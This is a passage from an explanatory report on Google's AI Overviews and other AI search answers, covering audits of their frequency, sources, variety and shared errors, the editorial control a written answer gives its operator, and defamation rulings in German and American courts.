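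Small effects are also less reassuring when they all go in the same direction. Imagine an election with 40 million voters, a quarter of whom read an answer that favours one candidate. If it persuades one reader in a hundred to switch from the rival, 100,000 people change their vote and the margin moves by 200,000 votes, or half a percentage point. Now suppose those 10 million people instead read 1,000 different sources, each equally persuasive and each as likely to favour one candidate as the other. Most of the influence cancels out, and the typical net switch is about 3,000 votes. In either case, a survey might fail to detect a shift of one reader in a hundred. Sceptics would answer that most people rarely read about politics, that the effect would fade before polling day and that rival campaigns would counter it. They may well be right about most elections, but half a point could still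 decide a close one.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much variety of opinion a society should give up for greater accuracy. Most of it turns on questions that researchers could answer:

- **Do people who ask about the same thing get substantially the same answer, and what else do they read?** Matthews's hope for a shared reality and the fear of correlated error both depend on the first part. The sceptics rely on the second.
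- **How much more can an operator do with a written answer than with a ranked list, and has anyone tried?** Optimists trust commercial incentives to keep the answers honest, so evidence of successful steering would hurt their case more than the sceptics'.
- **How often are the answers wrong or unsupported?** An error rate means little here without a comparison with the pages that the same people would otherwise have opened. It also matters how long a shared mistake survives before somebody corrects it.
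- **Do readers believe the answers, and for how long?** If they mostly don't, both the danger and the benefit shrink. If they do, researchers need to find out whether readers believe the false answers as readily as the true ones, and whether they do so outside politics, where they have fewer loyalties.
- **Will the sites that supply the answers survive?** Vox points out that chatbots are already taking revenue from news organisations. An answer that beats the top three links today could get worse if nobody can afford to write the pages behind it.

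## Whether the public really gets one answer

The public gets one answer to a question only if Google shows a written answer, the content of that answer is the same for everyone who asks, and other companies' systems give similar answers.

### Two audits of AI Overviews

Most of what outsiders know comes from audits of Google's output, and two large ones used very different designs.

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the American searches listed on Google Trends, Google's public record of queries that are popular or rising fast. Their program entered each one into Google from a data centre in Virginia, using a fresh browser so that no user's history could affect the page. It sent 55,393 queries, and 7,583 of the resulting pages had an Overview. The program saved each answer, its citations and the other links on the page. The team then rated the credibility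 of the cited sites and checked whether the cited pages supported the answers and whether they carried advertising.

Aral and colleagues used a fixed set of 11,372 queries to separate Google's decisions from changes in what people ask. Nearly nine in ten of the queries came from three public collections made up largely of questions. In autumn 2024, they ran the whole set from the seven countries that then had Overviews, using a commercial service that simulates a user's location. They ran it again from the same countries in late summer 2025 and from 236 others that autumn, for a total of 2.8 million searches.

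With this design, a change between the two years can come only from Google's system or the web it searches, not from users. But the team used only English queries, so its figures for Japan or Brazil describe what an English query gets there, and few people in those countries would search in English.

### How often an Overview appears

Xu and colleagues saw an Overview on 13.7% of their queries, while Aral and colleagues saw one on 67% of their American queries in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. Both figures can be right because the teams used very different Google queries.

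Half of the trending queries were about sport, most were two or three words long, and only 7.6% began with a question word. Two thirds of the queries that Aral and colleagues sent were questions. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other queries. If two thirds of Xu and colleagues' queries had been questions, and each type had kept its own rate, their overall figure would have been about 46%. The difference in the share of questions accounts for roughly three fifths of the gap between the two studies.

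Much of the rest probably comes from how new the topics were. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, because they sent several kinds of query with the same tools, all in December 2025. They got an Overview on 51.5% of a sample of real searches but only 8.1% of trending ones. Among the trending queries, the rate was 4.8% for topics that had taken off in the previous five days and 12.7% for older ones. This fits Google's statement that it holds Overviews back on fast-changing topics.

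Phrasing a query as a question matters less than these figures suggest. Grossman and colleagues took 1,000 questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and had an AI model reduce them to keywords, such as "first cell phone call". The share for which Google wrote an answer fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. People who type full questions mostly want explanations and facts, and Google writes answers to those however people phrase them.

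In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) drew 11,000 queries, spread evenly over eleven topics, from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches also used by Aral and colleagues and by Grossman and colleagues. An Overview appeared on 57.8% of the queries, ranging from 84% in business to 32% in travel.

| Type of query | Team | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
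| Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Product keywords from Amazon | Grossman and colleagues | 17.4% |
| Sample of real searches | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Natural Questions, spread over eleven topics | Huang and colleagues | 57.8% |
| Mostly question collections, United States, 2025 | Aral and colleagues | 67% |
| What a named politician is known for | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |
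| Requests for explanations, from Reddit | Grossman and colleagues | 94.6% |

The sample of real searches is probably the best guide to ordinary use, but it may overstate how often searches produce an Overview. Huge numbers of people type the same few words just to reach a particular site, and Aral and colleagues found Overviews on only 15% of such queries. They also put the average person's web searches at about four a day. Even if only a quarter of those produced an Overview, a typical user would see one every day, so the users Google counts in its published figures can't mainly be people who see one or two a month.

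Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 7.5% of trending political queries and took this as a sign that Google suppresses them on sensitive subjects. But the rate was just as low for climate queries, which were mostly about the weather, and not much higher for sport, where Google has no obvious reason to suppress them. Political queries may have produced few Overviews mainly because they were short and about breaking news. When Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress and each recent runner-up was known for, nearly every query produced an Overview. A voter is therefore very likely to see a written answer when looking up a candidate, but will mostly see links when following a scandal as it breaks.

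The share of Covid queries that returned Overviews rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link the rise to an order that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term, which ended federal efforts to curb misinformation online, and say that exposure jumped "almost overnight". Their data can't show either the link or the sudden jump, because they took no measurements between November 2024 and late August 2025. Google may instead have decided that Covid was no longer a fast-changing topic. The result rests on only 74 different queries, each sent from many countries, but the rise is far too large to be a sampling accident. Only half of the Covid answers came with citations, compared with 92% of the others.

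### Which sites the answers cite

The two audits contradict each other on whether Overviews cite better sources than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, and the other links on the first page averaged 0.611. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets, and divided sites into those with high credibility and all the rest. Overviews cited fewer highly credible sites and more of the others than ordinary search did.

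Xu and colleagues suggest that the second measure was too coarse. The criticism is fair, since the measure puts very different outlets in the same class, but it probably doesn't explain the contradiction. In an appendix, they rescored their own links with a factuality scale from the same rating service, and the Overviews still came out well ahead.

A better explanation is that the teams compared the Overviews with different things. Xu and colleagues counted all the links on the first page, more than 30 per search by their totals. About 41% of those links led to social media and other material posted by users, compared with 14% of the Overviews' citations. Much of the Overviews' lead in credibility therefore comes from citing fewer Facebook posts and videos. When the team counted only sites that also appeared in another set of ratings, the lead shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01, most likely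 because that set leaves out the big social platforms. The ordinary results were more credible than the Overviews when only the top one to five links were counted. This is the fairest comparison with what an Overview replaces, because most people never read past those links.

Other audits found similar results for questions that aren't in the news. For health queries, Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five ordinary results came more often from academic hospitals and government health services, while Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers. Grossman and colleagues also found that Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational sites. For queries about politicians, though, the share of sites with a questionable credibility rating was only slightly higher for Overviews (11.4%) than for ordinary search (10.6%), and about half of the sites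 had no rating.

The effect on quality seems to depend on the subject. On a trending topic, an Overview tends to cite a news story, while the full results page has many social media posts. On a lasting health question, it may cite a commercial site, while the top results include a hospital's site. All these scores also leave out many sites. Aral and colleagues could rate only about a fifth of their sites, and Xu and colleagues could rate about 60% of the Overviews' citations and half of the other links.

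The audits also seem to disagree on concentration, the extent to which a few sites get most of the links. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the five most common sites received 20.0% of the Overviews' citations but 47.0% of first-page links. The five sites Overviews cited most were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today. Aral and colleagues instead ranked sites by overall internet traffic and found that Overviews cited the thousand busiest sites more often than ordinary search did, and little-visited sites less often.

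A system can spread its citations widely and still exclude small sites. Suppose it cited the 500 best-known sites in the world equally often. Its top five would receive only 1% of the citations, so it would look very diverse by the method of Xu and colleagues, but a small specialist site would never get a link.

The finding about small sites is less certain. Grossman and colleagues also used a ranking by popularity, from a different provider, and got the opposite result. The top link in ordinary search led to one of the thousand most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, while the first citation in an Overview did so for 40.0%. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that most AI search systems cited less popular sites than ordinary search. Even in the supplement to the paper by Aral and colleagues, 23.3% of the sites cited by Overviews were missing from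 the list of the million busiest sites, against 21.2% for ordinary results. The team may have got a different answer in its main analysis because it averaged over queries, but a finding that depends on the method of averaging is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to small sites.

The teams agree more closely on how much Overviews overlap with ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the sites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and only 25.0% were among the top five results. The missing sites scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did appear on the page. Google runs related searches behind the scenes, which would produce this pattern. Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages instead of whole sites, and found that an Overview and the ordinary results had only 18% of their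 combined pages in common.

Google's ordinary results differ more from Microsoft's than from Google's own Overviews. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement that gives extra weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results scored 0.14 with Microsoft's and 0.23 with the Overviews. An Overview therefore brings in pages from outside the ranked list that most readers would not have found, although many readers will know those pages only through the model's summary.

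### How much variety one answer contains

More sources need not mean more points of view. Aral and colleagues measured what they call response variety. They split each Overview into sentences or bullet points, and each page of ordinary results into the short snippets that Google shows under the links. A language model then turned every piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the angle between two embeddings shows how much the texts differ. The variety of a page or an answer is the average over all pairs of pieces:

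variety = average of (1 − cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle between the two embeddings

If every sentence made the same point, the result would be close to 0. Overviews had less variety than ordinary results in every category. To test whether this only reflected a single author's style, the team had another model paraphrase a quarter of the texts, both Overviews and snippets, in the same way. The gap grew slightly wider. It also remained when the team used a different embedding model.

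The result is solid but less alarming than it looks, because a lower score can mean that an Overview left out a point of view or only clutter. For example, ten snippets about a child's bumped head might include one about concussion in football and one that advertises a clinic. These would add variety to the page without helping the parent, so an Overview that left them out would score lower but might be better. The score also measures variety within one answer, so it doesn't show whether two people who ask the same question read the same thing.

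Research on the models suggests that some variety is lost. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often kept returning to a few standard answers when a question had many valid ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the range of claims that models made about a topic. The range had generally grown over time, and it grew further when a model could consult retrieved documents, but every system still covered less than a simple web search.

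An Overview can also take a side on contested questions. Grossman and colleagues tested 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. A third of the Overviews opened with something like a yes or a no, compared with only 5.6% of the Gemini chatbot's replies.

### Asking the same question twice

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the set of pages it retrieves can change. Two people who type the same query may therefore see different answers. Grossman and colleagues tested this by sending each of 100 queries twice at the same time, from the same place and type of device. The two Overviews shared 66% of their combined sources, compared with 78% for ordinary results and 46% for Gemini. Changing the city made almost no difference, but switching between a phone and a computer lowered the Overviews' figure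 to 55%. Tiny edits to a query, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed the sources more in Overviews than in ordinary search.

The text of Overviews also changes. Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same trending query on different days, and only 0.06% of the pairs had identical wording. Some of these changes reflect new events, but *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a study of questions about pregnancy and baby care, notes that Google commonly rewords Overviews for identical searches. Its tests from five American cities found no significant difference between cities in whether an Overview appeared.

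Personalisation could split the public further, but there is little sign of it in Overviews so far. A member of Grossman's team ran the 100 queries by hand while signed in to a personal Google profile. The sources matched those of the anonymous searches as closely as two anonymous searches matched each other. The test covered only one person's search history, so it rules out only strong and obvious personalisation. None of these tests covers longer conversations, in which users supply their own context.

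Correlated error depends on whether the advice changes from one answer to the next, and comparing the answers' wording or sources can't settle that. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, found that identical queries often brought up substantially different sources while the answers remained similar in language. A thousand parents could read differently worded Overviews with different links, all telling them to keep the child awake. Answers with almost the same wording can also give opposite advice, as in "you can let the child sleep" and "you can't let the child sleep."

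*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) comes closer to measuring substance. The researchers chose 200 questions that call for a list, such as warning signs, institutions or products. In July 2026 they put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, collecting 60,000 answers in all. Between two answers from the same system to the same question, the first item on the list differed 32% of the time.

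That average amount of disagreement is what we would see if four in five people got one item in first place and the fifth got another, because two answers would then differ 32% of the time. In about seven out of ten of the tests, one item led its nearest rival by at least 40 percentage points. Answers were more stable for questions with an objective answer than for questions of taste. Product recommendations are less stable. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that two Overviews for the same query shared 42% of their combined products, and two Gemini replies shared 29%.

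This randomness weakens the argument about a single author but does not defeat it. If a false claim appears in 80% of the answers to a question, it will reach 800,000 of a million readers instead of all of them. The other 200,000 could alert the rest, but only if people compare their answers, and someone who asks again and gets a different reply may not know which one to believe. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right or test Overviews, so their study does not show how often a mistake in an Overview would be one of the stable answers.

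### Whether a second company gives a second opinion

Even if every Overview were identical, people who used other companies' systems could get different answers. How much variety this adds depends on how evenly the public is divided among the systems and how much the systems differ.

Search traffic is divided very unevenly. Grossman and colleagues estimate that if half of all Google searches produced an Overview, those searches would outnumber all daily searches on Microsoft's Bing by more than eleven to one. They also cite industry reports that ChatGPT receives more search queries a day than Bing, which makes it a more serious alternative to Google. Google's chatbot is also popular, but the same company runs both it and the Overviews.

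The formula for correlated error assumed that all sources were equally popular. When they aren't, the sum of the squared market shares replaces the term 1/*k*. Suppose, for illustration, that three operators supply 70%, 20% and 10% of a country's written answers. The sum is 0.54, so even if their errors were independent, they would provide only as much protection as 1.9 equally popular, independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure drops to 1.3. This calculation assumes that each person uses only one system, but the habitual chatbot users whom CNTI interviewed used more than one.

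The systems draw on different parts of the web. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 sites that Google's Overviews cited most often with the 100 that an OpenAI model with web search cited most often. About 39 sites were on both lists. The OpenAI model relied more on encyclopaedias and news agencies and cited almost no social media. Even Overviews and Gemini, which both use Google's models, had only 11% of their combined sources in common in tests by Grossman and colleagues. Some of this variety may disappear if Google completes the merger of its search products that Haynes describes.

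The answers also differ between systems. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that lists changed more when they switched systems than when they asked the same system again, especially for open-ended questions. When they asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed the buffalo race Kambala first every time. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports in every reply. For 14 of the 200 questions, one system almost always listed first an item that another never included. Anyone who consulted both would at least learn that other answers existed.

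### How far the models make the same mistakes

Different companies' models could still share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this with multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

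Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the test will mark both wrong, which would make good models in particular look alike in their errors. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well job applicants fitted a post. They measured those errors against human ratings, which are a matter of opinion.

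*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time. Someone who asked all 15 models about their rights and went with the majority would have done worse than someone who asked only the best model, which was right 90.5% of the time.

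*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted future events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. When an event surprises everybody, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, which raises the correlation. The human figure comes from earlier research, and human forecasters might also have had a higher correlation than usual on the 568 questions the models answered.

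The most dramatic claim that AI models give similar answers concerns creative tasks, as does the most thorough rebuttal. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the replies formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and analysed replies from the original study. They found many groups, but 80.5% of the new replies mentioned a river, so the models still heavily favoured one idea.

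Their more important objection concerns the baseline. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which were bound to be less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs already passed the original study's similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remained. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people might also have said that time is a river.

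Most of these tests don't resemble search as people now use it. The exam questions tested models' memory, and several of the models are old. Searching the web could make the systems' mistakes less alike, because they read different pages, or more alike, if those pages repeat one another. The closest evidence from live systems is Renault and colleagues' study of fact-checks on X, in which Grok and Perplexity agreed only about half the time, though people mostly asked them about disputed claims. The models may well agree on ordinary facts, share a few persistent misconceptions and disagree on anything controversial.

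This matters most to someone who wants to check an answer. Suppose every source is wrong 9% of the time, and a parent who has read a false statement in an Overview asks a chatbot from another company. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.77, as in the forecasting study, the chatbot would be right only 21% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of human forecasters, a second source would be right 73% of the time. No one has yet measured the correlation for the written answers that people see when they search.

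## How control over a written answer differs from control over a ranked list

Two people who ask Google the same question may get answers with different wording and links, but Google sets the rules its system follows in writing both. Google therefore has editorial control, meaning the power to decide what an answer includes, omits, stresses and cites, and whether an answer appears at all. It already had some of this power when it only ranked links.

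### Seven choices

Google can leave a page out of its index or rank it so low that almost nobody finds it, and either decision will probably keep the page out of the written answer too. A written answer adds another round of selection, because the model uses only some of the claims on the pages it retrieves. A hospital's forty-paragraph page may contribute one clause and still appear among the links.

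Order also matters in both a ranked list and a written answer. Ten pages can be ranked in about 3.6 million different orders, and the first few get most of the attention, so control over ranking is a real power. But ranking leaves every page as its publisher wrote it. In an Overview, order determines which fact comes first, and so what people read before they reach the "Show more" button.

Google controls little of the wording in a ranked list. It picks the snippet under each link and sometimes rewrites a title, but other people wrote the pages it links to. In a written answer, the model determines all the wording, including whether an event is called a "protest" or a "riot".

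The model also sets the level of certainty, since it has to write "causes", "may cause" or something vaguer. In a ranked list, each publisher decides how confidently to state its own claims.

A ranked list leaves out whole pages, while a written answer can leave out single facts. Someone who suspects that the top three links omit something can keep scrolling, but a reader of an AI Overview can't see which facts the model retrieved and dropped.

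A ranked list doesn't merge its sources, so two pages that disagree stay separate, each under its own name. A model that combines them into one text has to handle the disagreement somehow, and how it does so is an editorial decision even if nobody at Google has thought about the topic.

The operator also chooses whether to answer. People would notice if a search engine returned an empty page, but when Google withholds an AI Overview, the page looks the way search results used to look. Without audits, outsiders would not know that Overviews were rare on political news or had become common on Covid.

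Google's staff make these choices through the model's training, its instructions, the checks on a draft and the threshold for showing one, rather than by writing individual answers. Their control is imprecise because they can't foresee what the model will write about every village school. But changing many answers takes them little effort. A single instruction to prefer government sources on medical topics, for example, could change the selection, wording and certainty of millions of answers at once.

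### A question about wine

Suppose a man of 55 types "is a glass of wine a day good for your heart". Researchers disagree about this. Many studies have found fewer heart attacks among light drinkers than among people who drink nothing, but critics point out that some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were already ill. Alcohol also raises the risk of several cancers, which the man didn't ask about. An invented but plausible list of results might begin like this:

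1. A national health agency: "No amount of alcohol is completely safe"
2. A newspaper: "Light drinkers have healthier hearts, large study finds"
3. A heart charity: "Don't take up drinking for your heart: the evidence is weaker than it looked"
4. A wine producers' association: "The benefits of moderate drinking"

The man can see at once that the sources disagree, and he will probably discount the fourth. If he opens the newspaper story, he may learn who ran the study and who paid for it. But he can't see why the agency is ranked first, or whether the page that best explains the dispute is fortieth.

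From the same four pages, a model could write that even light drinking raises the risk of some cancers, that the health agency considers no amount completely safe, and that the evidence for a benefit to the heart is weaker than it once looked. It could also write that a large study found healthier hearts among light drinkers, that a heart charity advises against taking up drinking to protect the heart, and that heavy drinking raises the risk of some cancers. Both answers would be free of false statements, and Google could link every sentence to a source. The man would be more likely to have a drink after reading the second answer than after reading the first.

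| Google's choice | What the man can check with the list | What he can check with the Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Which pages made the list, and which come further down | Which links Google displays, though the model may have used others |
| Order | The order of the pages, but not the reason for it | Which fact comes first, but not the reason for it |
| Wording | Each publisher's own words | The model's words, unless he opens the links |
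| Omission | Whether another result fills the gap | Very little, unless he already suspects a gap |
| Certainty | Four levels of confidence side by side | One level of confidence |
| Merging | The disagreement, from the titles alone | The disagreement, if the model reports it |
| Silence | Nothing to check, since he always gets a list | Not why an Overview did or didn't appear |

Following the links is a good way to catch an invented claim, because the pages won't contain it, but a poor way to catch slant. In both versions, the linked pages would support every claim. To find out what the second version left out, the man would have to read and compare all four pages himself, which is the work the Overview was meant to save him.

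According to *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the German law firm TCI Law, Overviews end with a warning in small grey type that AI responses may include mistakes. On medical topics, Google adds that the text is for information only and that people should ask a professional for advice or a diagnosis. He would see the same warning under both versions, so it wouldn't help him choose between them.

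### Ranking was editorial too

Much of this control is older than AI. Ranking one page first out of a million is a judgement, and Google has always kept the details of its reasons secret. It has insisted in American courts that a ranking is an opinion. A company called Search King sued Google after losing its high ranking, and in 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma accepted Google's argument that the constitution protects rankings as speech. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of leaving their writings out of its American results. The judge compared a search engine's choices to those of a newspaper editor.

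It may be easier to hold a company to account for a written answer than for a ranked list, because people can screenshot, quote and dispute the claims in the answer. If Google moves a page from third place to three-hundredth, the search results don't show that it was moved.

This argument is right about inclusion, order and the omission of whole pages. It is much weaker on wording, certainty and merging, which Google had little or no power over when it ranked pages in a list. A demoted page also still exists under its author's name, and anyone who has the address can read exactly what the author wrote.

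LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, accepted a legal version of the argument on 1 June. A company in a perfume group wanted to stop Google from using its brand names in AI Overviews and AI Mode when people asked for "scent twins", which are cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, but the court refused. It called the AI texts a new search result format and held that a reasonably attentive user understands that Google is summarising other people's pages. It also found that Google has no decisive influence on what an answer contains, because that depends on what others have published and how well it fits the query.

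That last finding is hard to accept as a description of the technology, because Google trains the model, ranks the pages that the model reads and chooses which links to display. The court itself noted, in its statement of the facts, that the AI has to follow the system's rules for summarising web pages. But the judges were applying European trademark law, under which a company infringes a brand only if it uses the brand in its own commercial communication, and they had seen no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers in the answers. SKW Schwarz, another German law firm, notes that the answers in this case contained little that was not in the ordinary results below them.

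### The publishers and the "scam"

Four days earlier, on 28 May, a regional court in Munich had ruled on Overviews that went well beyond the linked pages (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The court found in favour of a publishing house, which has twelve imprints, and one of its subsidiaries.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as tricking customers into paid subscriptions, and included advice for anyone who received a bill. Six days later, the same search produced a differently worded Overview that also began with "Yes" and added that people had received bills after supposed phone calls that many of them couldn't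 remember.

The system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning mentioned neither publisher.

Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the Overview still contained much the same accusations, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The answers changed at some point before the ruling, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The mistake had lasted at least three weeks, including eight days after the lawyers first wrote.

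Google argued in court that it only ran a search engine, which displayed other people's information automatically. It said it therefore had to act only when somebody reported an obvious violation, and it denied that this was one, since customers had posted many complaints about the publisher on review sites. It also argued that sensible users can see from the links that an Overview summarises other sites, can check those sites, and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly.

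### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law distinguishes between being directly responsible for a violation and only contributing to one. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, held that a search engine normally only contributes. It reasoned that people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that no search engine could check every page it lists. A search engine therefore has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. In 2013 the same court had limited Google's duties for autocomplete suggestions to reported cases.

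LG München I refused to extend this protection to Overviews and held Google directly responsible. The court reasoned that the Overviews answered the question in new wording, beginning with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of those pages. It attributed these statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms. These features of the Overviews reflect choices about wording, certainty and merging, which a ranked list hardly allows.

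The court also found that the reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply. People can use the internet without Overviews, since a list of links already makes the web's mass of data manageable. Google can't investigate every page on the web, but it can compare its own text with the pages it draws on. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the victims of less obvious ones would have nobody to sue, because the websites never made the claims.

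The judges used a rule from press law to answer the argument that users can verify an Overview. A newspaper is responsible for a front-page statement that readers can understand without the article inside, because many people read only the front page. An Overview also makes sense without its sources, and the judges found no hint in these two that the content might be unreliable. They added that if people had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. This is hard for Google to rebut, since an Overview is meant to save people the reading. Google nevertheless repeated after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify", in a press statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

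The front-page reasoning would be less convincing if the small grey warning had already been there in January. TCI Law could not tell from the judgment whether it was, but doubts that a faint line at the end would have been enough. The firm recommends a prominent notice at the top.

The judges considered that Google might have to check a statement only after somebody complains about it, but they didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. The ruling therefore doesn't clearly require Google to verify every Overview before showing it.

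The injunction forbids Google to repeat eight accusations against the publishing house and most of them against the subsidiary. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000, and the order is not limited to Germany. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers lost on two points, including Google's claim that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court didn't think this claim damaged their reputation enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false.

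The order is provisional. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* and Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) both report that Google announced it would appeal. According to The Decoder, a Google spokesperson called the errors "specific and narrow". No appeal decision had become public by early December 2026. A decision by Munich's higher regional court would be final, because German procedure allows no further appeal in injunction cases.

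The Federal Court of Justice may take up the issue in another case first. On 12 May, the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court, according to Vetrugno (2026) in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. He sees German courts converging on liability, and also cites a Hamburg ruling about a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability for Overviews in principle. The Frankfurt judges still dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false, as PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, explains.

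The Berlin ruling, which Vetrugno doesn't discuss, partly departs from the pattern. The Munich and Berlin results are compatible if an operator is responsible only for claims that its sources don't contain. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because if Google makes a text its own by choosing the words and structure, as the Munich judges held, then even a perfectly faithful summary is Google's own.

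### Section 230 and the American cases

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider", so people can't successfully sue Google over defamatory pages that it merely links to. But the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Many lawyers conclude that a company whose model composes a sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it, and so has no protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have taken the same view.

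The opposing argument is stronger for an Overview than for a chatbot that answers without retrieving web pages. The statute's definitions also mention software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a faithful summary of other people's pages might count as digesting them. Even then, the statute would not protect a claim that appears on none of the pages.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, accuses Google of publishing a false claim about it. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling their contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. The company alleges in its complaint that none of the pages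 Google cited reported such a lawsuit, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had asked too late, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. The ruling left the case in state court, with Wolf River's claims still undecided.

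The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over the output of Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. He alleges that Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage an American court considers only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so she did not find Google liable. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal.

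Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The chatbot's output is poor evidence, because a language model can produce false statements about its own programming. But the judge refused to rule out the theory before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. If the case gets that far, Starbuck's lawyers could obtain instructions and internal test results that no outside audit can reach.

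Such a case is hard to win. A public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult to apply to a text that no person read before it appeared. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

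OpenAI's defence is close to the one that failed in Munich, but the journalist in the Walters case had chosen to consult a chatbot and had seen several warnings. People get Overviews by default, and TCI Law argues that they are probably less aware of the risk of error. An American court could therefore accept the defence for a chatbot and reject it for an Overview.

### What defamation law cannot reach

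A company that an Overview has defamed is well placed to find the mistake, because it searches for its own name, knows the truth and has money at stake. But many shared errors defame nobody, so there is no such victim to notice them. This was true of the Overview that told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and it would be true of one that gave the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

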